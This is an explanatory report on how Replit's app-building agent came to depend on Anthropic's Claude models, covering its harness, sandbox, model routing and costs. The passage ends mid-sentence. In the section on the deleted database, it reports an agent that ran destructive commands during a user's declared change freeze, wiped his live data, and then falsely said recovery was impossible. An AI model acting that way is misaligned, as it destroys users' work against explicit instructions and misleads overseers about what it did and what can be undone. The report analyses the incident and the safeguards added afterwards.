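# Replit's reliance on Anthropic's Claude models before October 2026

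## What does Replit sell, and why does it need other companies' models?

Replit is an American company that runs a website for making software. A user describes an application in plain language, and a program called Replit Agent plans it, writes the code, tests it and puts the result online. The planning and the code come from large AI models that belong to other companies. For much of its history, Replit Agent mainly used Claude, a family of models that Replit paid the AI company Anthropic to use.

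In October 2026 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic and that models from Anthropic's rival OpenAI gave consistently better results. The German news report *Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026) says that insiders contradicted him and said the two companies were still working together.

### From a browser tool to an app builder

Amjad Masad started Replit in 2016 with his wife, the designer Haya Odeh, and Faris Masad. He had been a founding engineer at Codecademy, which taught programming online, and had then run JavaScript infrastructure at Facebook. Replit's first product was a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything. The name Replit comes from "read-eval-print loop", an environment that runs a line of code and shows the result at once. According to Contrary Research, by February 2021 Masad was describing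 every project on the site as a full computer with its own network access, database and storage. So Replit could run applications some years before AI models could write whole ones.

In *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, a Platformer interview from the summer of 2026, Masad said he had wanted to let people build software without first learning to code, but found this extremely hard without AI. Replit Agent arrived in September 2024. In 2025, after trying Claude's Opus models and building things without reading the code, Masad concluded that people no longer needed to learn programming, and said so in public. Many engineers objected that users would end up with insecure applications. Building software by describing it to an AI, with little or no reading of the code, is commonly called vibe coding. Masad dislikes the term because the word "coding" puts off the customers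 Replit wants.

Those customers have greatly increased Replit's revenue. In *Replit at $106M ARR*, the research firm Sacra estimated in mid-2025 that Replit had gone from 15,000 paying customers, among some 40 million users, to 175,000 in twelve months, and that average yearly revenue per customer had risen from about $192 to about $575. Multiplying customers by revenue per customer gives an increase from roughly $3 million a year to roughly $100 million.

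The figures for 2026 are much larger. In March, investors put in $400 million at a valuation of $9 billion, three times that of the previous round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). Replit then counted 50 million users, including students, teachers and engineers, as Bowden (2026) reported in *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation*. The best revenue figure is an outside estimate by Asplund (2026), who in *Replit passes $500M/year* put the annualized rate at $525 million in April, up from $300 million at the end of 2025. Replit told Platformer it was on course for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, nearly double the April rate.

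Replit's revenue at the start of this growth is less certain. Platformer puts its total 2024 revenue at $2.8 million, while Sacra puts its annualized revenue at the end of that year at $16 million. Replit Agent launched in September, so the year-end rate could be far higher than the year's total, but that may not explain so wide a gap. By either figure, nearly all of Replit's current revenue came after it launched Replit Agent and began to depend on other companies' models for its main product.

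### What Replit builds and what it buys

Replit sells a service that helps people with no engineering background get software running. An AI model only takes in and returns text, so even correct code is of no use to a shop owner who has nowhere to run it. Anthropic acknowledges this in a case study of Replit as a customer, even though it sells models itself. It wrote that AI had sped up the writing of code, but that setting up environments, configuring deployments and managing infrastructure still shut out people with no engineering background.

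The core of what Replit has built is the sandbox, an isolated computer where an agent can write and run code without reaching anyone else's work. *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Luis Héctor Chávez, Jason Dellaluce and Abdulhussein, 2026) describes how Replit rewrote this layer from scratch, starting in November 2025. The old design used containers, which keep programs apart but let them share the host's kernel, the central part of its operating system. The new one gives each sandbox a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, which makes it harder for a fault or attack in one customer's project to spread beyond it. Replit moved hundreds of millions of projects to the new design and runs tens of thousands of these machines at once. The sandbox is surrounded by storage, network isolation, password and key management, databases and hosting.

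The second thing Replit builds is the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and checks. How much a harness adds is unsettled, and it determines how much of the product is really Replit's. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, reports in the company's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) that earlier harness work had raised Claude's performance at design and long coding jobs well above its baseline. This is evidence that two companies can get quite different results from the same model. But McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that the advantage keeps shrinking. On this account, coding agents began to work properly around Christmas 2025 because models and harnesses had improved together, and each new generation of models since then has learned to do some of the harness's work unaided, after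 which engineers delete that part of the harness. If McAteer is right, a growing share of what makes an agent good belongs to whoever trains the model. Replit would still have the sandbox, the databases and the hosting, because training a model does not provide them.

Replit buys access to models that work out what the user wants, decide how to build it and write the code. It buys this from model providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The newsletter *Coding Future Inside Replit* identifies Replit's weak spot as not owning the core models in its value chain. Replit does train some small models, including one that Masad told Platformer he had trained to estimate what a request would cost, but these are peripheral to the product and do not write the customer's application.

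Replit rents computing power as well as models. Its sandboxes began on Google's cloud machines. Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* says that Replit also gets Claude through Google, on a service that resells several companies' models, and that more than 100,000 Replit applications run on Google's hosting. But the rewritten sandbox engine can move between clouds, and Replit now installs its product inside customers' own Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. Computing power is close to a commodity, and much of the October argument between Masad and the insiders was about whether coding models are too.

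### One request, from prompt to website

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop types, "Make me a site where customers can book a repair slot, and email me when they do."

Before passing this on, the harness adds Replit's standing instructions, a list of available tools (such as creating a file, running a command or setting up a database) and a description of what the project already contains. It sends all of this as text to the model provider, which measures and bills the use of its models in tokens, units of text a few characters long.

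The model sends back a plan, then a request to use one of the tools, for example to create a database table with columns for name, date and time. It cannot create the table itself because it has no connection to the shop's project. The harness carries out the request in the sandbox and sends the model the result. If the command fails, the model reads the error message and proposes a correction, which the harness runs. This loop continues through the calendar page, the booking form and the email notice. At some point the harness also starts the site, tests it and sends the model any faults it finds. When the site works, Replit moves it from the sandbox to its hosting and gives the owner a web address.

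One consequence of this loop is that the cost of a job is hard to predict. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the record of the work so far each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the tenth call carries about 20,000 tokens, the first ten together carry about 110,000, and the first hundred would carry some ten million. Real bills grow more slowly, because harnesses shorten old material and providers discount text they have recently processed, but nobody knows beforehand how many rounds a job will take. Masad complained to Platformer that a single prompt on a vibe coding product might cost $10 or $20, or might use up a month's credits. The uncertainty grows with larger jobs. To deal with it, Replit (2026) introduced its newest product, Missions, in November 2026, in which a swarm of agents works towards a goal within a budget the customer sets.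 In the company's own trial, agents built a platform for monitoring applications in two days, within a limit of $3,000.

Once the booking site is online, it runs on ordinary code and an ordinary database, and it takes bookings without calling Claude or any other model, unless the owner asked for an AI feature. If a provider suddenly cut Replit off, the shop would go on taking bookings, but building new sites and changing old ones would stop until Replit had moved to another model.

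Most users get the model Replit assigns when they choose nothing, so being the default is worth far more to a provider than being one of the options. Since August 2026 paying subscribers have started in Free Mode, which runs only on Luna, a small and cheap OpenAI model. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when the agent judges a task too hard for Luna, it passes the work to a stronger model and switches back as soon as it can. A week later Replit extended this into model routing, which automatically chooses a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) gives a saving of 65% at equal quality compared with an earlier high-powered mode, based on the company's own tests. Subscribers on the Core and Pro plans can still pick a model by hand, so a model can lose most of its traffic on Replit and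 remain available to those who want it. Corporate administrators can restrict the list from which Replit chooses.

### Three kinds of reliance

Replit's dependence on Claude can be technical, financial or strategic, and a change that reduces one kind may not reduce the others.

Technical reliance means that the product works worse without the model. The test is to put another model in the same harness, give it the same jobs and compare the resulting applications. This standard is harder to meet for Replit than for a company that serves professional programmers, because a customer such as a repair shop owner mostly can't fix a model's mistakes as a programmer would. Reliance also varies by task. Masad told Platformer that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had become a better designer than Claude because it reasoned about a design before writing code, while Claude went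 straight to the code. That is one executive's judgement of products he sells, and it is little guide to how the models handle databases or long repairs. Still, it shows why there may be no single answer to how much Replit needed Claude. Switching models also takes work, since engineers tune a harness to a particular model's behavior.

Financial reliance means that the model's price determines what Replit can earn or offer. Subscribers pay a fixed $20 or $100 a month, but Replit pays its providers by the token, so a change in the token price changes Replit's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) unless Replit passes it on. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, and within three weeks Replit had made Luna the default. Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, told Forlini that the cut had made the new Free Mode possible. The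 cut helped Replit, but OpenAI controls the price and could also raise it.

Strategic reliance is a company's exposure to a supplier that can change its terms or compete for the same customers, and it can be severe even when the model is excellent and the price fair. In June 2025 Anthropic cut the Claude access of Windsurf, another company selling AI coding tools, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Replit was not up for sale to OpenAI, so the case does not apply to it directly. Competition from Anthropic was a more direct concern. A June 2026 briefing listed in The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* described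 customers growing fearful as Anthropic launched applications that competed with theirs. By that summer Anthropic had a design tool, Claude Design, and Replit had just launched its own, Replit Design, which included Kimi K3 among its available models.

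## How did Replit come to build on Claude?

Replit offered AI features for about two years before Claude became its main model, using models from several sources, including its own engineers. Claude became central when Replit moved from suggesting lines of code to building whole applications. Replit's own models were too small for that job, and according to Masad, OpenAI's did it badly.

### Ghostwriter and the first suppliers

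Masad had planned for AI before the technology was ready. In an early 2025 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, he described a slide from his 2015 pitch to investors. The plan was for Replit to attract hobbyists and teachers with a website, collect data on how people program, and train models on it for a more powerful tool. He tried some version of this every year. He first glimpsed something that worked in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and decided to reorient the company because of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. OpenAI has called Replit an "early user of GPT-3", according to Fortune, so the two companies were working together years before Replit built an agent on Claude.

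The first large product to come of this was Ghostwriter, a coding assistant that Replit released to the public on 31 October 2022, according to LogRocket. Its main feature, code completion, guesses the next few lines as a programmer types, so it must be fast to be useful. Replit started from CodeGen, an open-source Salesforce model with two billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and trained a model about half that size to imitate it. This brought the median response time below 400 milliseconds. For a feature that explained code, quality mattered more than speed, so Replit used OpenAI's largest code models. Another model, fine-tuned from CodeBERT, searched open-source code. Replit called the arrangement a "society of models".

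Ghostwriter gained a chat assistant in January 2023. On 28 March Replit announced a partnership with Google that would give Replit's developers access to Google's large general-purpose models through Ghostwriter (Google Cloud, 2023). Google would supply the models through Vertex AI, the service through which Replit later got Claude. Google did not become the main supplier. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, Masad said in October 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available to Replit's paying users.

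### Replit's own code models

Replit was also training models from scratch. In a 2023 post, its engineers gave three reasons. They could tailor a model to the web languages most popular on the site, Replit would be less dependent on "only a handful of AI providers", and the model would be cheap enough to offer to a student coding on a phone in India, which the commercial models were not.

The first of these models, replit-code-v1-3b, came out on 3 May 2023 (Willison, 2023, *replit-code-v1-3b*). It had 2.7 billion parameters, and Replit trained it on 175 billion tokens of code, repeated three times. TubeGraph, in a summary of a podcast interview, puts the cost of training Replit's three-billion-parameter model at about $100,000, which is small compared with the running cost of using a commercial model in a free product.

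A successor trained on a trillion tokens followed in October. After further training on Replit users' public code, it beat CodeLlama 7B, a model more than twice its size, in Replit's own tests. The same week, Replit turned on basic AI features for all its users, 23 million by its own count. VentureBeat's *Replit brings open source AI developer tools to all users* dates the change to 9 October. Replit also dropped the Ghostwriter name at that time and kept the most powerful models for subscribers.

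At the height of its own training effort, Replit ran small models for code completion and bought the strongest model it offered from an outside supplier. It hoped its data would eventually close the gap between them. Semafor's *Startup Replit launches a ChatGPT-like bot for coders*, from February 2023, identified that data as the company's advantage. Users had written 240 million programs on the site, and Replit could see a project from the plain-English request through to the hosted application. Few other companies had records of the whole process.

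### From failed agents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Masad wanted an agent well before he could build one. Replit tried with GPT-3, but the model could take in so little text at once that engineers had to summarize each finished function in a sentence and feed that back in. The models of 2023 stayed coherent for longer, but still not long enough. In early 2024 a member of the AI team showed Masad a prototype that he felt was close to working, and around the release of GPT-4o he put the whole company on the project. Replit laid off staff in May, partly to save money and partly to clear away other work. Even then, Masad told Sequoia Capital, the team was stuck fixing one bug after another.

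Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Masad called it a "huge unlock". He most valued the length of its output. The model could write thousands of tokens of coherent code at a time (he thought up to 32,000), close to a complete small project. With GPT-4o, an agent wrote one function, tested it and went on to the next, and he considered so many short rounds far too expensive. He also complained that OpenAI's models were lazy and would insert a comment partway through a program saying that the rest of the code went there.

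LangChain, whose software Replit used to build and monitor the agent, gave a similar account in a case study published soon after the launch, *Transforming how users build software from scratch*. According to LangChain, editing files was one of the harder parts of the job. Replit first tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, but that produced no breakthrough. The large improvement came from switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

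Masad set 5 September 2024, his birthday, as the deadline for the launch. At least one team member quit over it, believing the product was not ready, and Masad later conceded that this person was partly right. Early users were excited to see an agent set up a database and put an application online, but many later users were disappointed. Replit spent the autumn fixing the agent and took it out of beta in December.

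The date when Claude became the main model is a little less certain than these accounts suggest. Masad was recalling it some months later, and Michele Catasta later still. In Anthropic's case study *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud*, updated in 2026, Catasta dated the choice to "back when Sonnet 3.5 came out". There were also two models of that name, because Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Google Cloud's customer page *Replit* names the upgraded version as the one behind Replit Agent. Albergotti (2025), in *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs*, credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet with making the agent possible and cites its record score that October on SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, but that score can't explain the agent's launch because it launched in September.

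Replit most likely launched the agent on the June version and moved to the upgrade within weeks. Claude's central role in the agent by the end of 2024 is well documented, but that it was already central at launch is an inference, though a strong one. Replit has given no figures for how much of the early agent's work went to other models.

### Why Replit stopped competing on models

By January 2025 Replit had dropped the idea of a proprietary model, Albergotti reported after interviewing Masad. Masad explained at the time that Replit's data mattered less than he had expected. Anthropic had produced a model good enough for an agent without any of that data. "I just didn't think it was going to come this fast," he said. He still planned to use the data to fine-tune larger models made by others.

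Catasta (2025) gave a more practical reason a few months later in *Building Replit Agent v2*, a LangChain conference talk available as a rough machine transcript. He said the AI labs were releasing new models every couple of months, so Replit gained more by exploring what each one could do than by training its own. He left open a return to open-source models once the pace slowed.

Masad gave the last explanation, which was based on Anthropic's spending, on the podcast 20VC on 25 April 2026. The episode's page, 20VC's *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing* (2026), lists among its topics why Replit had not built its own model, as the rival coding tool Cursor had. Podcast Digest's *Replit CEO*, an automated summary of the episode, has Masad saying that in 2023 Replit trained models that beat GPT-3.5 at coding, but that Anthropic "was spending $100B on agents" and it would have been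 "a dumb fight to pick". The figure should not be taken literally, because an automated summary can garble a number and Anthropic had raised only a small fraction of that sum when Replit was making the decision. The comparison still holds, because Replit had trained a useful model for around $100,000 while Anthropic had billions.

These explanations are compatible, and the earliest is probably the most informative, because Masad gave it soon after the decision and it was awkward for him, since he had said for years that Replit's data would be an advantage. Of the three reasons for training models in 2023, customization now mattered much less, because a general model did better than a tailored one. Low cost still favored small models, but only for tasks they could do. Depending less on a few providers was as sound a goal as before, but Replit gave it up to get a working agent. Masad recognized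 the risk that any competitor could buy the same model from Anthropic, and he asked Albergotti at the time, "what is the durable moat?"

### Buying Claude through Google

Replit's documented way of buying Claude is through Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Replit had moved to Google's cloud several years earlier, after an outage at its previous provider, and Google had helped it grow with credits from a startup program. When Replit needed Claude for its agent, it could buy access from its existing cloud provider. Anthropic has described Replit as "a major Claude customer on Vertex AI globally" and wrote that Replit also got early access to new Claude features through Vertex AI. In its updated case study, Anthropic describes the 2026 version of the agent as still running Claude on Google Cloud.

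Replit may also have bought Claude directly from Anthropic, but there is little evidence for this. None of the three customer pages, two by Anthropic and one by Google, mentions a direct purchase. A person in finance and operations at Replit, interviewed for Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms*, said that whenever a user runs an agent, "you're paying OpenAI or Anthropic or your own GPU bills". The interviewee was explaining why such businesses have low margins, and someone who bought Claude from Google could easily have said the same. Catasta has also talked about trying Anthropic's research previews before release, which shows that the two companies worked closely together but not that Replit bought Claude directly.

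Google also sells its own Gemini models on the service through which Replit got Claude. Replit was already using one of them, the small and fast Gemini 1.5 Flash, in Replit Assistant, a companion tool for fixing errors and adding features. It could therefore try an alternative to Claude without finding a new supplier, but to switch it needed a model that worked as well in the agent. In 2025, Replit's engineers fitted the agent more closely to Claude.

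### Claude in the second and third agents

Replit built its first agent from separate model runs, with a manager, editors and a verifier, because models at the time reasoned worse as their input grew longer. It kept each run's input short and wrote ordinary code to pass work between runs. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Masad took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model to stay coherent through long chains of actions. Replit began rebuilding the agent around a single main loop, leaving more of the decisions to the model.

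Replit announced the result, Agent v2, in release notes dated 28 February 2025, which said it was "now powered by Claude 3.7 Sonnet". It was available at first only to users who joined an early-access program. The advanced mode of Replit Assistant moved to the same model. Masad also credited Anthropic's model in his own announcement. Replit compared the two agents in trials that gave some users the old version and others v2. With v2, new users were twice as likely to put an application online, and heavy users were five or six times as likely. Masad gave these results to Sequoia Capital as a measure of the whole redesign, so they don't show how much of the gain came from Claude.

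Masad also said that Cursor had trouble when it adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that its users disliked the result. He said this was because the new model tended to make a series of decisions, while Cursor was built to send one request and get one answer. Replit's redesigned agent let the model work that way.

Replit also committed itself to Claude by not letting users choose the model. Catasta said that the agent was built on Claude 3.7 and that other, faster models did accessory jobs where speed mattered. Offering a choice of main model would have meant writing and maintaining a separate set of instructions for each. He described going from one set to three as a great deal of extra work, according to ZenML's *Autonomous Coding Agent Evolution*. This was sensible for a small company, but it meant Replit was not keeping a second main model ready for customers.

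Anthropic used Replit in its marketing throughout this period. When it launched computer use, Anthropic named Replit among six companies exploring the feature and said Replit was using it to develop a way of checking applications while the agent built them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it published a quotation from Catasta saying that tests of building web applications from scratch had revealed "advancements far beyond other models". The quotation still appears in Anthropic's *The best AI for developers*, alongside similar praise from Canva and Vercel. Because a supplier chooses which customers to quote and Catasta gave no figures, the quotation is weak evidence that Claude was better than its rivals, though it is better evidence that Replit was willing to be seen as Anthropic's customer.

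Replit's release notes are more useful because they record what users actually received. On 23 May 2025 Replit wrote that the agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and invited people to see what they could build "with the latest from Anthropic". Agent 3 followed in September. Temporal, whose software helps long-running agents keep track of their progress, says Replit had by then refocused its whole business on the agent. In its updated case study, Anthropic says Replit chose Claude in 2024 and stayed with it through several generations of models, which covers Agent 3 only by implication.

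In the same case study, Catasta says Replit received early versions of new Claude models, worked out what they could do, and then hurried to finish the next version of its agent. The two companies launched on the same day at least once, and he was delighted with the publicity. Working this way also meant that Replit timed its releases partly around Anthropic's.

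## What work did Claude do inside Replit Agent?

Claude ran the agent's main loop, choosing each action and writing the code. Other models did smaller jobs, such as shortening old material and searching files. Replit's own software carried out the actions. This division of work is best documented for the first agent, because Michele Catasta went through its models in a talk. For later versions, Replit usually named only the main model.

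### Planning and choosing tools

The agent first uses the model to turn the user's request into a plan, which lists the pages, data and features the application needs and the order in which to build them. The harness saves the plan so that it isn't lost when the harness later trims the conversation. In the first agent, the manager did the planning. ZenML's *Building a Production-Ready Multi-Agent Coding Assistant*, a summary of Catasta's talk, says Replit relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the agent's central operations. In September 2025, Replit made planning a separate mode, in which users can ask questions and get a to-do list before the agent builds anything.

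After that, the model works by asking the harness to run tools. According to LangChain, the first agent had more than 30 tools, most of which needed several settings. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered a standard format for tool requests, but Replit found it too unreliable for tools this complex, so it had the model write each request as a line of code in a cut-down version of Python. If the line didn't fit the tool's definition, the harness rejected it and the model tried again. About 90% of the requests were valid. That figure reflects Claude and the Python format together, and some of the valid requests may still have been the wrong ones to make.

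The second agent went back to the standard format because the model providers had by then put a lot of effort into it, Catasta said in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *The Three Pillars of Autonomy* (2025). This is a small example of the shift from harness to model that McAteer describes.

Replit also steers the model with instructions, but this became difficult in long sessions. The more rules engineers added, the less reliably the model followed them, especially rules in the middle of a long input. ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) summarizes the method Replit published that January. Before each step, a small classifier running on a fast, cheap model uses recent events to select which of several hundred short reminders apply, if any. The harness puts those at the end of the input, where text influences models most, and removes them afterwards.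 In one experiment, a reminder to use several tools at once led the agent to run 15% more tools per loop than the same words did in the standing instructions. With more than three or four reminders at a time, the benefit shrank and sometimes turned negative. The experiment shows that an instruction's position matters, but Replit named neither the cheap model nor the main one, so the result can't be credited to Claude.

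### Writing files and running the program

To help the first agent find the files it needed to change, Replit fine-tuned its own embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can match passages with similar meanings. Claude wrote the changes, and the harness applied them and saved a version of the project at every major step so that the user could go back to an earlier one.

The only published measurement that isolates Claude's contribution concerns this step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, from autumn 2025, quotes a customer as saying that its error rate on an internal code-editing benchmark fell from 9% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 0% with Sonnet 4.5. InfoQ's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified, Extends Coding Focus beyond 30 Hours* (2025) attributes the statement to Catasta, so the figure is Replit's.

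Neither company said how many edits the test included or what counted as an error, and how much the result means depends on both. In a test of only 20 edits, a model that still failed 9% of the time would make no errors about 15% of the time, but with 200 edits that would almost never happen. Catasta went on to praise "higher tool success at lower cost", which suggests that the test checked whether the edit went through, and perhaps not whether the program then did what the user wanted. The price per token was the same as for Sonnet 4, so the lower cost presumably came from fewer repeated attempts.

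Broader tests showed smaller improvements. In the same announcement, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that the new model raised its scores on whole jobs by 12%. So Sonnet 4.5 most likely eliminated nearly all of one kind of mechanical failure that had been common in Replit's agent. That would help in a loop that may edit files hundreds of times. But the comparison is between two Claude models, so it doesn't show how Claude performs against its rivals.

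Once the files are in place, the harness runs the program in the sandbox. Abdulhussein and colleagues explain that the harness currently keeps some virtual machines running and attaches the customer's disk to one when needed. The model sometimes ignores errors in the output, so when they keep appearing in the browser's log, the harness adds a one-line notice that mentions the new entry and names the tool that opens it. The model then fetches the details itself, which keeps long logs out of its input unless it needs them.

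In 2024, Claude did the main work in Replit's first agent, while a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI compressed the growing record of the work and did what Catasta called "watchdog" tasks. By late 2025, Catasta reported that with good compression, even ambitious jobs mostly fit within 200,000 tokens.

### Testing, repair and deployment

Catasta's team found that more than 30% of the features in new applications were broken when the agent first connected them. A button might do nothing when clicked, or a page might show invented data instead of reading the database. Catasta calls these "painted doors" and said that almost every application had at least one. That is consistent with the 30% figure, since if each of ten features has a 30% chance of being broken, fewer than 3% of applications will have no broken features. Catasta gave no sample size and didn't say which model had written the applications.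 The code-editing score doesn't capture these failures, because an edit can succeed and still leave a feature broken.

The first agent relied on its users to find such faults. Its verifier took screenshots and ran some checks, but it often asked the user to try the application, which users didn't want to do. Replit automated this testing with Agent 3 in September 2025. The model writes a test as a script for Playwright, a library that controls a web browser. For a repair shop's booking site, the script might fill in the form, submit it, reload the page and check that the booking is still there. The harness runs the script and can also read the logs and query the database. The agent can rerun the script after later changes, so its tests accumulate.

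If all of this fails, the agent falls back on computer use, which works from screenshots. Replit had experimented with Claude's version a year earlier, but mostly avoided computer use because it was slow and expensive. Catasta said scripts were roughly ten times faster and ten times cheaper, though Replit claimed only three times the speed in its launch announcement.

The main agent decides when to test, a subagent runs the tests, and the harness discards everything but the last observation. When the main agent did both the coding and the testing, the mixture of code changes and browser observations confused it. Catasta didn't name the subagent's model. It may have been Claude, since he said models in general are very good at writing Playwright scripts, but a cheaper model could plausibly have done the testing.

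The main model then fixes the problems the tests find. Replit said Agent 3 could repeat this cycle for up to 200 minutes without help. Errors compound over long runs. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a 50-step run has only a 36% chance of finishing without a mistake. Catasta had noticed that the first agent's reliability dropped quickly at about that length. The first agent stopped every five steps to check whether it had made progress, and could return to an earlier state if it hadn't.

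By January 2026, Replit had added a way for a stuck agent to get help from a different model. When the classifier detects repeated failures or circular edits, the harness suggests that the agent consult the second model, which draws up a new plan without seeing the failed attempts. The stuck model only has to recognize a good plan, which is easier than producing one. Replit uses a different model because a model tends to favor its own output. Replit did not say whether the second model came from a different provider, so one Claude model could have been advising another.

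Deployment needs a model less than any other step. The user publishes the application in a few clicks, and Replit has not documented a particular model for this step. If publishing fails, the agent can handle the error like any other.

### Claude, Gemini and Replit's own models in 2026

In his 20VC interview of April 2026, Masad described how Replit divided work among model providers. The fullest written accounts of his answer are two automated summaries, Podcast Digest and another with video timestamps, which agree on the main points. Anthropic's models were the "workhorse" for the core agent because they stayed coherent over long runs. Google's Gemini models gave the best performance for the price on jobs such as code search, so Replit used them for cheaper subagents. The video's chapter list confirms that he discussed how Replit routes tasks across Anthropic, Google and custom models,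 but not his exact words.

Replit had good reason to pay for the strongest model in the main loop and save money elsewhere. A search subagent might read 40 files to find where a booking form saves its data, and return three file names. This takes a lot of reading but little judgement, and if the subagent misses a file, the main agent can search again. A poor decision by the main agent is harder to fix, because everything it builds afterwards may depend on it.

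Masad's third category was in-house models, for tasks where Replit had useful data of its own and commercial models were no longer improving much. The evidence for this category is weaker. Podcast Digest's main example is a customer-support model built by another company, Intercom, and Masad said the chance to train models was reopening. He was probably describing a plan more than how the agent worked that spring.

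Customers' use of Claude also depended on the agent's mode. On 17 April 2026, a week before the interview came out, Replit moved Power mode to Claude Opus 4.7. Customers could also choose Lite or Economy mode in the toolbar, or Turbo mode in the advanced settings, but the release note named a model only for Power, so it doesn't show what the cheaper modes used. In June Replit introduced High Effort mode, which ran on Claude Fable 5, a model that was temporarily off the market. Replit was therefore still choosing new Claude models for demanding work two months after Masad had said that coding models were approaching a plateau.

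Later in 2026, it became harder to tell which model handled which step. According to Replit's documentation for the Free, Power and Max modes, model routing can select a different model as the task changes. Two customers with the same request could get different models, and one customer could get several during a job.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 the agent deleted the live data of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. He had spent nine days building an application with the agent, and both the application and its database were on Replit, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It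 then told him he could not get the data back.

The agent's claim that a rollback was impossible was false. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin first wrote that Replit had assured him it couldn't be done, and then that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said rollbacks covered database changes. According to SFist (2025), Replit attributed the agent's claim to hallucination, meaning that the model had produced a plausible statement with no basis in fact.

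The model was probably Claude Sonnet 4. According to its release notes, Replit had moved the agent to that model on 23 May, eight weeks earlier, and it didn't release the next major version of the agent until September. This is an inference from the dates. Fortune didn't name the model Lemkin was using, and mentioned another Claude model, Opus 4, only as an example of how long AI could code unaided.

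If it was Claude, then Claude made two serious mistakes by running a destructive command against explicit instructions and giving false information about the recovery. Lemkin's case seems to have been part of a pattern. In its January 2026 account of steering the agent, Replit acknowledged that earlier models sometimes made dangerous deletions without asking the user. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain an error will produce a humanlike explanation whether or not it describes what happened.

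Replit made the larger mistake, because it gave an agent doing development work access to the production database, which let a model's error reach a running application's real records. The freeze also seems to have existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Masad responded to complaints about it by promising a mode in which the agent could plan and chat but not change the code, which implies that users had no such lock before. He didn't publicly blame the model, and wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". No model follows instructions every time, so a platform can only make such a deletion impossible by withholding access.

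Over the weekend, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that an agent working on an application could damage only the development data. Masad also announced better rollbacks and staging environments, where customers can try out changes before they go live. Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent would also have to consult Replit's internal documentation, which might have prevented the false claim about recovery. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

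Replit delivered much of this. It released the planning mode in early September, and its current guide shows a rollback dialog that lists exactly what it will restore, with a checkbox for the database. None of these changes required a different model. A model that followed instructions more reliably would have made the accident less likely, but any provider's model could have caused it under the old database arrangement. In February 2026 Replit again gave the agent access to production databases, this time to view and query them.

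### How much of Replit's model use was Claude?

Neither Replit nor Anthropic has published Claude's share of Replit's model use, whether in tokens, requests or money. Podcast Digest comes closest to giving a figure, saying that Anthropic remained the workhorse but that Replit "now sends more tokens to Gemini" for code search. This could mean that Gemini was handling more tokens than before, or more than Claude. The second automated summary describes the same division of work but doesn't compare volumes.

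Even if Gemini handled more tokens, Claude could still have done most of the important work. Suppose a search subagent reads 300,000 tokens of code on Gemini and returns a 2,000-token answer, and Claude then uses 100,000 tokens to plan and write the change. Gemini has processed about three quarters of the tokens, but Claude has made the decisions and written all of the code. The split in spending would also differ from the split in tokens, because Replit chose Gemini for these jobs partly for its price.

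Other parts of Replit also used models. Customers can use a feature called AI Integrations to build applications that call a model themselves, and Replit added Claude Opus 4.5 to it in February 2026. These applications keep calling the model for as long as people use them, even if the agent never works on them again. Replit's staff also use agents to investigate incidents, review code and sort support requests, but the company has not said which models those agents run on. Changing Replit Agent's main model would not necessarily have affected either of these uses.

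## What did Claude cost Replit, and who paid?

Neither Replit nor Anthropic has published how much Replit paid for Claude. But in October 2026 Masad gave cost as one of his reasons for turning to OpenAI, according to البديل's *مسعد ينهي شراكة Replit مع Anthropic ويتجه لـ OpenAI* (2026), an Arabic news report. List prices, Replit's charges to its customers and a few figures on its gross margin allow a rough test of that reason.

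### The price of a forty-step job

An illustration shows what it costs to resend the growing record of the work at every step. Take a job of 40 steps. The first call contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and project files, and each step adds another 2,000 tokens of code, commands and error messages. By the last call the model is reading 98,000 tokens. The input for the whole job is

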